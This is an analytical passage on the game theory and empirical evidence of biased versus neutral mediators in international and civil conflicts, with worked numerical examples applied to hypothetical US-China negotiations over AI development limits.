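If A believes the mediator, its expected result rises to 59.6. After hearing "yielding", A expects 66 from the high demand, so it makes that demand. After hearing "resolute", it expects only 34 from the high demand, so it settles for 50. Talks now fail only when the mediator has judged B yielding but B refuses the high demand, which happens 6 per cent of the time.

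Whether A should believe the mediator depends on the mediator's payoffs. Suppose a breakdown lowers the mediator's payoff by 40, and let *b* be the weight the mediator puts on what A gets.

| What the mediator thinks of B | Payoff from saying "yielding" (A demands 70) | Payoff from saying "resolute" (A settles for 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 66*b* − 4 | 50*b* |
| Resolute | 34*b* − 36 | 50*b* |

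A mediator that thinks B is resolute will say so at any *b* of zero or more. A mediator that thinks B is yielding (the first row) will say so only if 66*b* − 4 is at least 50*b*, so *b* must be at least 0.25. A neutral mediator, with *b* = 0, gets −4 from telling the truth and 0 from lying. It therefore always says "resolute", A ignores it, and the risk of breakdown stays at 42 per cent. This also hurts the neutral mediator, whose expected loss is 16.8 but would be 2.4 if it could bind itself to tell the truth.

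B also has a reason to accept A's friend as mediator. An uninformed A would have demanded 70 anyway, so a yielding B loses nothing from the mediator's report, and a resolute B gets an offer of 50 instead of a probable breakdown. This fits Zartman and Touval's observation that parties accept mediators close to their opponents. If an uninformed A would have settled for 50, however, the friend's report could only increase A's demands, and B should reject the mediator.

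There is no upper limit on *b* in this example, because the mediator shares A's losses from a breakdown as well as its gains. The mediator in Kydd's own model cares about the division and its own cost of conflict, but not about A's cost of fighting. If it cares enough about the division, it will call B weak to prevent a concession that A would want to make. The acceptable range can be narrow. In Kydd's illustration, where the mediator's information is wrong 40 per cent of the time, his formulas imply that the mediator must value A's share at between about 0.78 and 1.38 times the weight A gives it, so a vague sympathy for A would not be enough. Even inside the range, A and the mediator can get stuck in an equilibrium where the mediator's statements are random and A ignores them.

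### What the result depends on

The neutral mediator loses its credibility because it wants peace. Fey and Ramsay (2010) point out in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* that an informed mediator with no preference between war and peace could tell the truth. In the worked example, doubling the mediator's cost of breakdown from 40 to 80 also doubles the *b* it needs to be credible, from 0.25 to 0.5. By this reasoning, a mediator that thinks an unrestrained AI race would be a catastrophe needs a stronger attachment to its listener than one that thinks it would merely be regrettable. Concern about the risks of AI might qualify someone to mediate in other ways, but it gives a government reason to discount their claims about its rival's resolve.

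Results also depend on how bias is defined. Robert Rauchhaus used a similar model in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006) and found that biased and impartial mediators can both help, but impartial ones do better. Salamanca, in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (2023), reports that Kydd attributed the disagreement to different definitions. Kydd's unbiased mediator does not care how the parties divide the prize, whereas Rauchhaus's impartial mediator prefers a settlement in the middle and his biased mediator prefers one more extreme than either party's ideal.

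A preference for even divisions can make a mediator honest in some disputes. Suppose A had to choose between insisting on 50 and conceding to get 30. A mediator that disliked lopsided deals would want A to insist on 50 whenever B seemed likely to accept, so A could believe it when it advised a concession. In Kydd's terms, that mediator is on A's side in this choice, even though most people would call it impartial. In the original example, where A chooses between 70 and 50, the same mediator would have more reason to claim that B was resolute than one indifferent to the division.

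Kydd also explains why suitable mediators are hard to find. The mediator must favour A but know something about B that A does not. People usually learn about a government by working closely with it, and those who do tend to adopt its point of view. Haig's long association with British officials helped him judge what Britain would do, but it also gave Argentina a reason to distrust him.

The model is also limited because only A receives advice. In most real talks both sides have to concede, and A's friend is no more credible to B than Haig was to Argentina. One solution is balanced mediation, in which each mediator warns its own friend. Kydd mentions another possibility, a single mediator that agrees with A on one issue and with B on another. In talks between the United States and China, for example, a government might share the American position on inspecting data centres and the Chinese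 position on chip sales. Each side could then believe that government on the issue where it shared that side's position.

### Where the mediator's information comes from

Kydd's mediator has its information from the start. Fey and Ramsay ask what happens if it has to get the information from the disputants. In the worked example, a yielding B that admitted its weakness would face a demand for 70 and be left with 30, but it could get 50 by claiming to be resolute. B therefore has the same reason to bluff to a credible mediator as to A. If the mediator is not credible, B can safely tell it the truth, but only because A will ignore what the mediator passes on, so A learns nothing useful in either case.

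Fey and Ramsay prove that, in a wide class of bargaining games, the parties can reach any result a mediator could bring about by talking directly, whatever the mediator's bias and however many private meetings it holds. In the direct conversation they construct, each side announces its costs and a random number, and the pair of numbers selects one of the recommendations the mediator might have made. They assume that either side can always choose war over a deal, that each side's private information concerns its own costs or preferences, and that the mediator can neither change the payoffs nor gather information independently.

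Some mediators have their own sources of information. When India and Pakistan came close to war in 1990, the American official Robert Gates visited both governments and shared findings from US intelligence and war games, which indicated that neither would gain by fighting. Such sources can reveal troop movements or the amount of oil under a disputed territory, but they are much less helpful for judging a leader's resolve or ideological commitment, which may be what the other side most wants to know. In a dispute over AI, a mediator with satellite images could estimate how much computing capacity a country was building, but would have trouble discovering how much risk of falling behind that country's leaders would tolerate.

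### Neutral mediators that hide weakness

In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) reach a more favourable result for neutral mediators by changing what the parties hide. In their model, each side hides its strength, which affects what both sides would get from a war. The mediator is impartial and has no money or outside information. It meets each side privately, keeps what it hears confidential, and proposes terms that either side may refuse.

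In this example, two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and war would destroy a fifth of it. Each side has a 40 per cent chance of being strong. If two equally strong or equally weak sides fight, each ends up with 40 on average. If a strong side fights a weak one, the strong side gets 60 and the weak side gets 20. A strong side will therefore refuse an equal split if it knows that its opponent is weak. With these numbers, the formulas of Hörner and colleagues yield the following plan for the mediator.

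| What the two sides tell the mediator | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 60–40 in the strong side's favour three times in four, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 three times in eight, and otherwise quits, after which they fight |

When the mediator offers a strong side 50, that side cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. Given that offer, the two are equally likely, so war would also bring it 50 on average, and it has no reason to refuse. A weak side that pretends to be strong may get a better offer, but it risks war with a strong opponent, which would leave it with only 20. The two effects cancel exactly, so the weak side gains nothing by lying.

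Under this plan, war breaks out 10 per cent of the time. If the two sides instead announce their strength to each other openly, the lowest rate of war they can achieve by telling the truth is about 13 per cent. If they exchange no information, the rate is 40 per cent. Hörner and colleagues also prove that their mediator prevents war as often as an arbitrator who could force the parties to accept a settlement.

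The plan works only if the mediator will actually quit with some pairs of strong opponents. If it kept looking for a deal, every weak side would claim to be strong. Kydd had already objected to plans of this type, arguing that a mediator who has learned enough to prevent a war would not let one happen. Hörner and colleagues accept that without a commitment to quit, mediation may be no better than direct talks. A mediator with a long career might keep such a commitment to protect its reputation in later disputes. A mediator handling a single AI crisis, in which failure could be disastrous, would find it much harder to do so.

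Whether this model or Fey and Ramsay's fits a dispute over AI depends on what the rivals do not know about each other. If each is unsure how close the other is to a much stronger system, and therefore how well it would itself do in a race, a discreet neutral mediator could help by filtering what it passes on. If each is unsure only how much the other would mind a pause, filtering would achieve no more than direct talks could.

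### Biased mediators that follow a fixed plan

Salamanca also assumes that the mediator can commit to a plan for passing on information. One party privately tells the mediator what it knows, and the other party then decides what to do. The mediator has no stake in that decision, but it is biased because it designs the plan to give one party the best result on average, before anyone knows the secret. Since the mediator follows its plan, the question of whether it will lie does not arise.

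The best mediation plans are often deliberately vague. Suppose rebels may be either determined or war-weary, and the weary ones want to pass for determined. A mediator can sometimes describe determined rebels to the government in the same words it uses for weary ones. The government then can't be sure that rebels described this way are weary, which protects weary rebels enough for them to be honest with the mediator. The government still learns something from the mediator's reports.

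In Salamanca's model, whether a mediator's bias matters depends on two quantities. The first is the probability that the informed party is the type that would gain by lying. If it is too high, no mediator can help. The second is the ratio of how far the decision-maker would change its action on learning the truth to how far the informed party would want it to. When this ratio is below two, mediators choose the same plan whichever party they favour. When it is two or more, a mediator serving the informed party passes on nothing, because disclosure would hurt that party too much on average. A mediator serving the decision-maker still passes on what it can. Salamanca offers this as a possible reason for Svensson's finding that government-biased mediators do better than rebel-biased ones in civil wars.

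Salamanca and Kydd agree that if the direction of bias matters, the mediator should lean towards the listener, but for different reasons. In Kydd's model, this bias gives the listener a reason to believe the mediator, while in Salamanca's it makes the mediator willing to talk. When bias matters in Salamanca's model, even a mediator that adds up the two parties' benefits with equal weight generally chooses the plan that is best for one of them.

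The informed party may also dislike the mediator on offer but be afraid to refuse. If only those with something to hide refused mediation, refusing would reveal that they had something to hide. In Salamanca's model, all types of the informed party therefore accept or refuse together. A government may thus agree to mediation by its rival's friend only because it fears what a refusal would suggest.

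The models so far assume that the parties know their own interests. Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle diplomacy*, drop this assumption. Their mediator moves between the parties, privately helping each discover what a settlement is worth to it and proposing terms along the way. They show that this procedure can always reach an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation cannot. This seems relevant to AI, where a company may not know what an inspection would cost it until someone has gone through the details with its engineers.

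### Paying and punishing

A mediator with enough leverage can secure a settlement even if A doesn't believe what it says about B. In the worked example, A expects 53.2 from the high demand and gets 50 by settling, so any reward for settling worth more than 3.2 would persuade A to settle, and talks would never break down. A neutral mediator would willingly offer this reward, because avoiding breakdown is worth 16.8 to it. A penalty of 8 on A if talks fail would also be enough, since A would face it 42 per cent of the time if it made the high demand. In practice, A would exaggerate what it expected from the high demand to get a bigger reward.

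Kydd's argument against neutral mediators therefore applies to those that provide information, and does not settle whether neutral mediators can succeed by using rewards or penalties. A mediator that uses rewards or penalties must convince A that it will deliver them. Closeness to A makes a mediator's warnings and promises of reward more believable, but it can make its threats less believable, because a mediator that cares about A would suffer from carrying them out.

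The two mechanisms are hard to separate in historical evidence. Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that a challenger did worse when the mediator was its ally. Kydd's model predicts this, because a party believes its friend's advice to concede. But many of the mediators were great powers, and Kydd admits that they may have moved their allies with rewards and threats instead.

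### Why information cannot cure a commitment problem

Uncertainty is only one reason bargaining fails. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), on which most of these models draw, distinguishes uncertainty from the commitment problem, which can arise even when the parties know everything relevant about each other.

Suppose two rivals would each get 50 if both paused their training runs and 40 if both raced. A rival that raced in secret while the other paused would get 70, and the other would get nothing. Both know these figures. Each gains 20 by racing if the other pauses and 40 if the other races, so both race and get 40, although both would prefer the 50 from a joint pause. Since neither is mistaken about anything, nothing a mediator says about their resolve will change their choices.

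The problem can also arise when a deal or the passage of time changes who is stronger. A weaker state that expects to overtake its rival may sincerely offer moderate terms today, but it cannot bind itself to accept the same terms once it is ahead. Its rival may therefore prefer a confrontation now to bargaining later from a worse position.

A guarantor can help by changing the payoffs. In the example, a penalty of more than 20 would remove the gain from cheating on a rival that pauses, if the penalty were certain to follow. If the guarantor detected only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be more than 40. Better verification therefore allows a guarantor to threaten a smaller penalty. Each rival would still have to expect the other to comply, because pausing while the other raced would be worthwhile only if the expected penalty for racing exceeded 40.

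An apparent commitment problem is sometimes partly an information problem, because some rivals would keep the agreement and others would not. In Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), which models mediation between parties that distrust each other, an unbiased mediator is more likely to be believed. The figures above illustrate why. Suppose a mediator knows that one rival would cheat. If it vouches for that rival anyway and the other pauses, their combined payoff is 70, compared with 80 if both race. A mediator that cares equally about both will therefore not vouch for the cheat. A mediator biased toward the cheat would, because its side would get 70 instead of 40, and so would one that wanted a signed agreement regardless of the consequences. In Kydd's 2003 model a false warning makes peace more likely, whereas a false assurance here leads to exploitation, which an even-handed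 mediator wants to prevent.

Vouching works only if at least one rival is trustworthy. If both would cheat, an honest mediator can only confirm their suspicions. Information about compliance is more useful, and Fey and Ramsay accept that institutions can help by monitoring behaviour that the parties could not otherwise observe. But reporting a breach deters cheating only if the report has consequences, such as a guarantor's penalty or the other side's return to racing. The threat to resume racing may be enough when a breach brings a small lead that the other side can make up, but it is unlikely to deter a developer that expects one secret training run to put it permanently ahead.

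## Laboratory experiments on biased and powerful mediators

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people a biased or an impartial mediator, which removes the selection effect. They cannot do this with real disputes such as the Falklands talks, where the mediator had ties to Britain. The participants in these experiments are mostly students, who bargain over points or small sums of money. Psychologists have used such experiments mainly to study how people judge a mediator, and economists to study whether a mediator changes what people do.

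### Ties and conduct

Wittmer, Carnevale and Walker (1991), in *General Alignment and Overt Support in Biased Mediation*, separately varied a mediator's ties and the terms the mediator proposed. Some participants had a mediator who gained when the participant gained, and others had one who gained when the participant lost. The mediator then recommended terms that favoured the participant, treated both sides evenly or favoured the opponent.

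Participants distrusted a favourable recommendation from a mediator aligned against them and rated that mediator as less acceptable. Wittmer and colleagues call this the "Trojan horse effect". An unfavourable recommendation seemed to do less harm when the mediator was on the participant's own side.

Peter Carnevale and Sharon Arad ran a similar experiment in 1996, summarised in Carnevale and Choi's *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes* (2000). University students negotiated with the help of a mediator that was really a computer program. They judged mediators who made even-handed suggestions to be the fairest, and a mediator's proposals affected their judgement more than its initial alignment did. When students had expected a mediator to be hostile, clearly even-handed proposals made it more acceptable to them, which the researchers called "fairness pays". Students also forgave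 an unfavourable proposal more readily if they had expected the mediator to be on their side.

Parties seem to forgive a mediator's ties to the other side if it acts fairly. Such a mediator gains by being even-handed but can lose a party's trust by being generous to it. If an American ally were mediating between the United States and China, it might do better to propose the same inspections for both than to offer China lighter ones, because Chinese officials would wonder what was wrong with the offer. Kosygin took care to be even-handed at Tashkent, where he kept Soviet press coverage balanced and alternated which country's name came first.

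These experiments mostly measured opinions of the mediator, and a party can think a proposal fair and still refuse it. Even-handedness is also harder to recognise outside a laboratory. A single ceiling on training runs may suit the leading developer better than one trying to catch up, even though it looks equal. An even split is also not always the best fair proposal. In *The Influence of 3rd-Party Power and Suggestions on Negotiation*, Conlon and colleagues (1994) distinguished a compromise, the obvious solution that favours both sides equally, from an "integrative" suggestion, which gives both sides the highest value possible. A mediator who wants to look fair may be tempted to settle for the compromise.

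A mediator's suggestions can also help parties save face, even if the mediator has no power to reward or punish them. According to Carnevale and Choi, laboratory studies from around 1970 showed that negotiators could make a concession without feeling weak if the mediator had suggested it and took responsibility for it. The effect was strongest when time was short and the negotiations were hostile.

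### Punishment and a shared pool

Eisenkopf (2009), in *Mediation and Conflict Management*, recruited 323 students at the University of Konstanz for a shared-resource game to test what a mediator's power adds. Two players, A and B, had a pool of twenty balls and could each take as many as they liked in any of three rounds. A ball was worth one point in the first round, two in the second and three in the third. Any balls left at the end were worth four points each, and the players split those points equally.

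If both players left the pool alone, each earned 40 points, or €16. A player who emptied it in the last round while the other held back earned 60 points and left the other with nothing. If both tried to empty it in that round, each earned 30. The players faced a commitment problem, as two AI developers would over a joint pause. Selfish players who expect the pool to be emptied in the last round should empty it in the first round.

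In most versions of the game, a third student, C, acted as mediator. When communication was possible, C sent both players the same opening message and then chatted with each of them separately before the second and third rounds. A and B could not talk to each other. In some versions C was also a guarantor and could take points away from either player after each round, though this reduced C's own earnings.

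When C could punish but not talk, in every group somebody took balls from the pool. The threat of punishment made players take less, but the cost of the penalties used up most of the gain. When C could talk but not punish, somebody took balls in about 60 per cent of groups, much the same as when A and B talked without a mediator. When C could do both and was impartial, the figure fell to 14 per cent.

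Eisenkopf then varied the interests of mediators who could both talk and punish. The impartial mediator earned the average of what A and B earned. The biased one earned two-thirds of A's total plus one-third of B's, and the disinterested one received a fixed 40 points.

| Mediator | Groups in which someone took balls | Mediators who opened with a threat to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 2 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
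| Biased towards A | 5 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Disinterested | 7 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Eisenkopf concluded that a biased mediator was as successful as an impartial one, and the published version, Eisenkopf and Bächtiger's *Mediation and Conflict Prevention* (2013), also reports similar results for both. Players' earnings after penalties did not differ significantly between the three kinds of mediator. But the groups were so small that, if bias made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap as large as five conflicts against two more than a third of the time. An experiment of this size would probably not detect an effect even if bias doubled the risk of conflict.

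There is better evidence that the biased mediators did not simply favour A. They had no financial reason to protect B in the last round, because they would earn 40 points whether they took their two-thirds share of the 60 points A could grab or both players cooperated. Even so, B did no worse than A on average.

Threats seem to have mattered more than the mediator's interests. In groups where the mediator opened with a threat to punish, nobody emptied the pool. Biased and disinterested mediators made such threats less often, so interests may matter mainly because they affect willingness to threaten. This part of the evidence is weaker because the mediators chose whether to threaten, and those who did may also have been more persuasive in other ways.

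When cooperation broke down, the losing player ended up with an average of 8 points if the mediator could only talk, compared with 14 if the mediator could neither talk nor punish. Some players had promised to cooperate and then emptied the pool in the last round, when the other player trusted them. A mediator who collects assurances from AI developers but cannot respond to a breach could likewise leave the most trusting developer worst off.

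Mediators could also influence players without punishing them. One biased mediator advised both players to take nine balls each in the third round and leave one. Both pointed out that this would earn them less than leaving the pool alone, but the mediator assured each that the other would follow the plan, and both complied. Together they earned 58 points from those balls instead of the 76 they could have earned.

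*Communication and Conflict Management* (2015), a later experiment, found less value in the power to punish. Participants could repeatedly spend money on a conflict over a prize. After talking, most stopped spending and did not start again even when they could no longer communicate. Adding a third party who could punish did not improve on this. Talking worked less well when participants could not divide the prize, which would be a problem in AI if both rivals believed that the first to build a much stronger system would take everything. Whether a mediator needs the power to punish therefore seems to depend on how much the parties can achieve by talking and how tempting it is to cheat.

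### Facilitation and manipulation in simulated crises

Political scientists have used more realistic exercises to compare styles of mediation. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) combined historical data with experiments on human subjects, in which trained mediators followed different protocols in simulated crises. Some mediators acted as manipulators, while facilitators were restricted to milder methods, such as helping the parties communicate. Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues later published scenarios based on a crisis between Ecuador and Peru.

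In the simulations, parties with a mediator were more likely to reach agreement than those without one, had shorter crises, and were more satisfied with the outcome. Manipulative mediators were more likely than facilitators to achieve favourable results, which supports the view that power helps mediators.

It is less clear whether pressure secures agreement but leaves parties less satisfied. Wilkenfeld and colleagues report that parties were more satisfied with mediation than without it, which suggests that mediation does not usually leave them resentful. But comparing mediated with unmediated crises does not show whether parties liked a manipulator's agreements as much as a facilitator's. Eisenkopf measured earnings, and pressure in his game cost mediators and players money through penalties. Participants in a simulation also do not have to live with the agreement afterwards, so their satisfaction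 is a poor guide to whether they would keep it. Evidence on how long real agreements last has to come from statistics on wars and crises.

### Neutral mediators who keep secrets

Hörner and colleagues' model predicts that a neutral mediator with no power can reduce the risk of war by keeping what each side says confidential. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested this prediction in twelve sessions of twelve people each, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. Pairs of players divided a prize of 100, and each player was secretly either strong or weak. If they failed to agree, the prize shrank to 70. A strong player facing a weak one then took all 70, while two equally matched players got 35 each.

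The players described their strength to each other, to a computer or to another student. The researchers told everyone that the computer would follow the model's best plan, which included deliberately ambiguous even splits and occasional refusals to mediate. The results below are from sessions where half the players were strong.

| Who heard the players' claims | Weak players who admitted that they were weak | Disputes that ended in agreement |
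|---|---|---|
| The other player | 31% | 57% |
| A student mediator | 38% | 50% |
| The computer | 57% | 55% |
| The computer, as the model predicts | 100% | 87.5% |

Players were more honest with the computer than in direct talks, as the model predicts, but they reached no more agreements. The same was true when only a third of the players were strong. In that case, honesty among weak players rose from 30 per cent in direct talks to 64 per cent with the computer, while 49 per cent of disputes ended in agreement in direct talks and 46 per cent with the computer.

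The plan fails because it needs everyone to be completely honest. Even then, a strong player is only just willing to accept an offer of 50. If some weak players pretend to be strong, the opponent is more likely to be weak than the plan assumes, and the strong player does better by fighting. In the experiment, strong players who had told the truth rejected more than a third of offers of 50. Weak players who lied also caused the computer to refuse mediation more often. Individual players lost little by lying or rejecting offers, but together these choices caused many more conflicts than the model predicts.

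Casella and colleagues estimate that student mediators lowered the rate of agreement by about eight percentage points compared with direct talk between the parties. The mediators had no training and did not have to follow a plan. They earned 60 points if both sides accepted their proposal, 40 if they withdrew and 20 if a player rejected it, so they had some reason to walk away from hopeless disputes. Professional mediators might do better, but the parties could still lie to them.

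Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Mediated Talk*, obtained a more favourable result in a simpler game, in which only one player had private information and the mediator passed on a deliberately imprecise version of the message. Players were more willing to reveal what they knew through the mediator than in direct talk and gained moderately as a result, but they still revealed less than theory predicts. In a dispute over AI, by contrast, both sides have secrets. A discreet mediator might learn more about each side's progress than the rivals would tell each other, yet be unable to turn that knowledge into an agreement.

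### From students to governments

Participants in these experiments had little money at stake. Casella's earned $28 on average for about ninety minutes, and Eisenkopf's could earn €16 by cooperating to the end. Eisenkopf also kept players anonymous and assigned their roles at random, so existing rivalries could not explain their behavior. This makes cause and effect clearer, but it leaves out the history that makes many real disputants suspicious of a mediator, such as decades of arms deliveries to a government's enemy. The students instead learned about a mediator's bias from a rule about who gets paid. Fair conduct may therefore make up for a mediator's ties to one side less easily in real disputes than in the laboratory.

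Carnevale and Choi were more optimistic. They applied the findings to the Korean talks of the late 1990s, treating the United States and China as co-mediators between South and North. Each was close to one Korea, so it could put unwelcome proposals to that side and win over the other by being fair. The talks ended in 1999 without a peace agreement, but one failure between such bitter enemies is weak evidence against the idea.

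Students also negotiate only for themselves, whereas Begin had to consult his parliament and Galtieri could not commit the rest of the junta. Similarly, an official negotiating limits on AI might trust the mediator but still have to persuade a legislature, the security services and the country's own developers, who had not seen the mediator at work. A mediator willing to take the blame for a concession would be more useful to such an official than to a student.

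## Statistical studies of wars and crises

Statistical studies cover hundreds of real disputes, including many that no historian has written about at length. The parties had far more at stake than students in a laboratory, and researchers can check years later whether an agreement held. But nobody assigned the mediators at random, so these studies face the selection effect that experiments avoid.

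### What the datasets count

The International Crisis Behavior project lists crises between states, mostly short episodes with a high risk of war. The Issue Correlates of War project lists longer-running claims by one state against another, for example over territory or a river. Studies of civil wars often start from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts fighting between a government and a rebel group once it has killed at least 25 people in a year. Researchers then add their own records of who mediated.

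Success rates depend on whether a study counts disputes or attempts. The Issue Correlates of War data contain 244 claims between 1816 and 2001. Mediators made 532 attempts to settle 132 of these claims, about four per claim. Of these attempts, 219 (41 per cent) either produced an agreement that the parties complied with or settled the claim altogether. A mediator that fails three times and succeeds on the fourth try has a success rate of 25 per cent if the study counts attempts and 100 per cent if it counts disputes.

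Researchers measure bias by ties that an outsider can see. Svensson looks at past behaviour, so a government that has supported one side in a civil war counts as biased towards that side. He treats a team as biased if any member is. In *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, the political scientist Elizabeth Menninga describes Burcu Savun's 2008 distinction between absolute and relative bias. Absolute bias is the mediator's closeness to one party, whatever its relationship with the other. Relative bias is the difference between its closeness to each party. If a mediator's ties to party A rate 9 out of 10 and its ties to party B rate 8, its absolute bias towards A is large but its relative bias is only 1. Savun argued that relative bias matters more for the outcome.

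These measures leave out how the mediator behaved in the talks. A government that armed one side and then ran fair negotiations still counts as biased. In Carnevale and Arad's experiments, a mediator's proposals affected students' opinions more than its ties did, so the statistics on wars may lack one of the more important variables. They can test whether ties help or hurt, but they provide little evidence about impartiality.

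Some studies measure a mediator's leverage by its resources, such as trade or military strength, and others by its actions, such as offering aid or threatening sanctions. Resources are easier to measure, but a mediator may never use them. Actions are a more direct measure of the leverage used, but mediators choose them in response to how the talks are going. Pressure will look more effective than it is if mediators apply it only when a deal is within reach, and less effective than it is if they apply it only as a last resort.

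### Which side the mediator favours

Svensson's 2007 study of internal armed conflicts between 1989 and 2003 is the best-known statistical evidence that biased mediators can succeed. Svensson found that mediators biased towards the government were particularly effective at bringing about negotiated settlements. According to Menninga's summary, mediators biased towards the rebels had no effect on whether the parties reached an agreement.

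Svensson attributes the difference to a commitment problem on the rebel side. A government already has international recognition and usually the stronger army, while a settlement gives the rebels recognition and a share of power they did not have before. The government fears they will use this new position against it. Rebels can ease that fear by accepting a mediator that will protect the government's interests. A mediator close to the rebels does not give the government this reassurance.

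This explanation depends on one side gaining a new position through the agreement. Something similar could happen if a government negotiated with an AI company that wanted legal recognition for its safety rules. It is less likely between the United States and China, which already recognise each other and would both give something up. Svensson's result therefore gives little reason to prefer a friend of either country as mediator.

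A second study, published in 2009, compared the contents of peace agreements in civil wars from 1989 to 2004. Agreements brokered by biased mediators were more likely to include power-sharing, the return of displaced civilians, and security guarantees from third parties. Compared with neutral mediators, those close to the rebels more often secured a share of political power and outside guarantees, while those close to the government more often secured territorial power-sharing and the amnesties already mentioned. Svensson reasons that a biased mediator insists on stronger provisions to protect its own side, while a neutral one may accept a weaker agreement that stops the fighting.

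Svensson treats these results as tendencies, and his summary gives their direction but not their size. Under his coding rule, a team with one member who has supported the rebels and three neutral members counts as biased. Some of the apparent advantage of bias could therefore come from neutral mediators working alongside biased ones, and Svensson thinks such coalitions may be particularly effective.

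Afa'anwi Che, writing in E-International Relations, objects that strong provisions are useless if one side later rejects them. He cites Rwanda, where a Hutu government that thought the 1993 Arusha terms favoured the Tutsi rebels dismissed the agreements as scraps of paper. He also argues that fifteen relatively calm years after the Cold War are too short a period to judge by, since pressure produces agreements quickly and facilitation takes longer to produce peace. The first objection is stronger, because Svensson's 2009 study counted provisions but did not track what happened to them. Outside guarantees and power-sharing may well make peace last, as Svensson believes, but the study does not show this.

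### Knowledge, interest and degrees of bias

Bias may matter partly because biased mediators often know the disputants well. A government that has supplied an army for ten years, for example, knows a good deal about it. Savun's 2008 study, *Information, Bias, and Mediation Success*, tried to separate the effects of bias and knowledge, and found that both were associated with successful mediation. This is compatible with Kydd's prediction that a party will believe a warning from a mediator on its own side. But it also means that if a study doesn't measure knowledge, its estimate of the effect of bias could include some of the effect of knowledge.

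A mediator can know the parties to a dispute well without being allied to any of them. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels, in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, argue that experienced diplomats who know a country, its combatants and its civil society are more effective mediators, because combatants have reasons to misrepresent themselves and an informed mediator is harder to mislead. In an AI dispute, the equivalent might be a mediator whose staff had worked at several frontier developers and could tell when a company exaggerated the cost of an inspection.

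Bias can also affect which procedure the parties choose. In *Bias and the Effectiveness of Third-Party Conflict Management Mechanisms* (2011), Stephen Gent and Megan Shannon compared mediation with arbitration and court rulings. They argued that governments are reluctant to let a biased third party issue a binding decision, and that binding decisions are better than mediation at ending disputes over territory. If they are right, bias does harm by making governments less likely to choose the more effective procedure, even if it makes no difference to mediation itself. That harm would be small in a dispute over AI limits if the parties would refuse a binding ruling from anyone.

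In the doctoral dissertation *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*, Lee (2013) examined 294 mediations by states in disputes between other states from 1945 to 1999. Lee's "impartiality" concerns a mediator's ties, so it is closer to an absence of bias than to fair conduct. Lee argues that impartiality makes the parties trust the mediator's fairness, while a strong interest in the dispute makes them trust its capacity, since a mediator with something at stake is more willing to use its resources. The sum of the two qualities predicted success, though neither did alone.

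Impartiality may appear to make no difference on its own, even though it adds to a mediator's total score, because more impartial mediators tend to have less interest. If three mediators scored 9, 5 and 1 for impartiality and 1, 5 and 9 for interest, each would have a total of 10 and should do equally well, so impartiality would appear not to matter. Yet any of the three would do better with more impartiality and the same interest. If this explanation is right, the most promising mediator for the United States and China would be a government that was close to neither but badly wanted limits on AI.

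The degree of bias may also matter. Favretto expects mildly biased powers to do worse than both highly biased powers and unbiased ones, which succeed by looking for terms that both sides find acceptable. Her evidence is a formal model and American and British interventions in the Balkans, not a statistical test, but it shows that such a test could go wrong if it ignored the degree of bias.

Researchers studying the same disputes can find opposite effects of bias if they define it differently. Suppose highly biased and unbiased mediators each settle 60 per cent of disputes and mildly biased ones settle 30 per cent, with equal numbers of each. A researcher who counts both highly and mildly biased mediators as biased would find that biased mediators succeed 45 per cent of the time and unbiased ones 60 per cent. A researcher who counts only the highly biased ones would find 60 per cent for biased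 mediators and 45 per cent for everyone else.

### Pressure and the life of an agreement

Studies of leverage also reach different results depending on when they measure success. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) analysed international crises from 1918 to 2001. It compared facilitation, formulation and manipulation, which correspond roughly to Zartman and Touval's three roles, on three outcomes: whether the parties reached a formal agreement, whether mediation helped end the crisis, and whether tension between the parties declined afterwards.

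Manipulation had the strongest effect on both formal agreement and the ending of the crisis. Facilitation did most to reduce tension in the longer run. The data go back to 1918 and include the whole Cold War, so they also weaken Che's suggestion that forceful mediators look good only in the calm years after 1989. However, they concern crises between states, and the mediator's style rather than its bias.

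Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace*, used crises from the same period to explain why the short-term and long-term results differ. Mediation helps the parties find and accept terms in the short term, but it can also create artificial incentives, which are reasons to sign that exist only while the mediator is paying attention. As the mediator's influence declines and the parties' demands change, the agreement may be less durable than one they would have reached alone.

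A government might expect a payoff of 55 from fighting on and 50 from the terms on offer. If a mediator promises aid worth 10 for as long as the government complies, the agreement is worth 60 and the government signs. Three years later the mediator has a new leader and other priorities, and the aid stops. The agreement is worth 50 again, so the government does better by fighting. Without the mediator, the two sides would have fought longer, but stopped only at terms that each preferred to war even without aid.

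An agreement can break down even if the aid continues, because the parties' demands can change. If the same government uses the truce to rearm and now expects 65 from a war, the aid no longer makes up the difference. The mediator would have to pay more each time one party grew stronger. Few mediators could afford to provide aid for decades, as the United States did after Camp David.

Beardsley argues in *The mediation dilemma* that mediation involves a trade-off, because it has a strong record of reducing hostilities but often leaves a fragile peace. A government trying to stop a massacre may reasonably accept an agreement that will probably fail in five years. In *Using the Right Tool for the Job*, Beardsley (2013) accordingly advises mediators to adjust their leverage to the conflict, from hosting talks to heavy-handed involvement.

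Mediators whose agreements fail more often can still produce more lasting settlements. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 20 similar disputes, forceful mediators obtain 12 agreements in the first group, of which 6 last five years, and facilitators obtain 8 in the second, of which 5 last. Only half of the forceful mediators' agreements survive, compared with 63 per cent of the facilitators', but the forceful mediators produce one more lasting settlement. Pressure would therefore look worse than facilitation in a study of signed agreements alone, but better in a study of all disputes.

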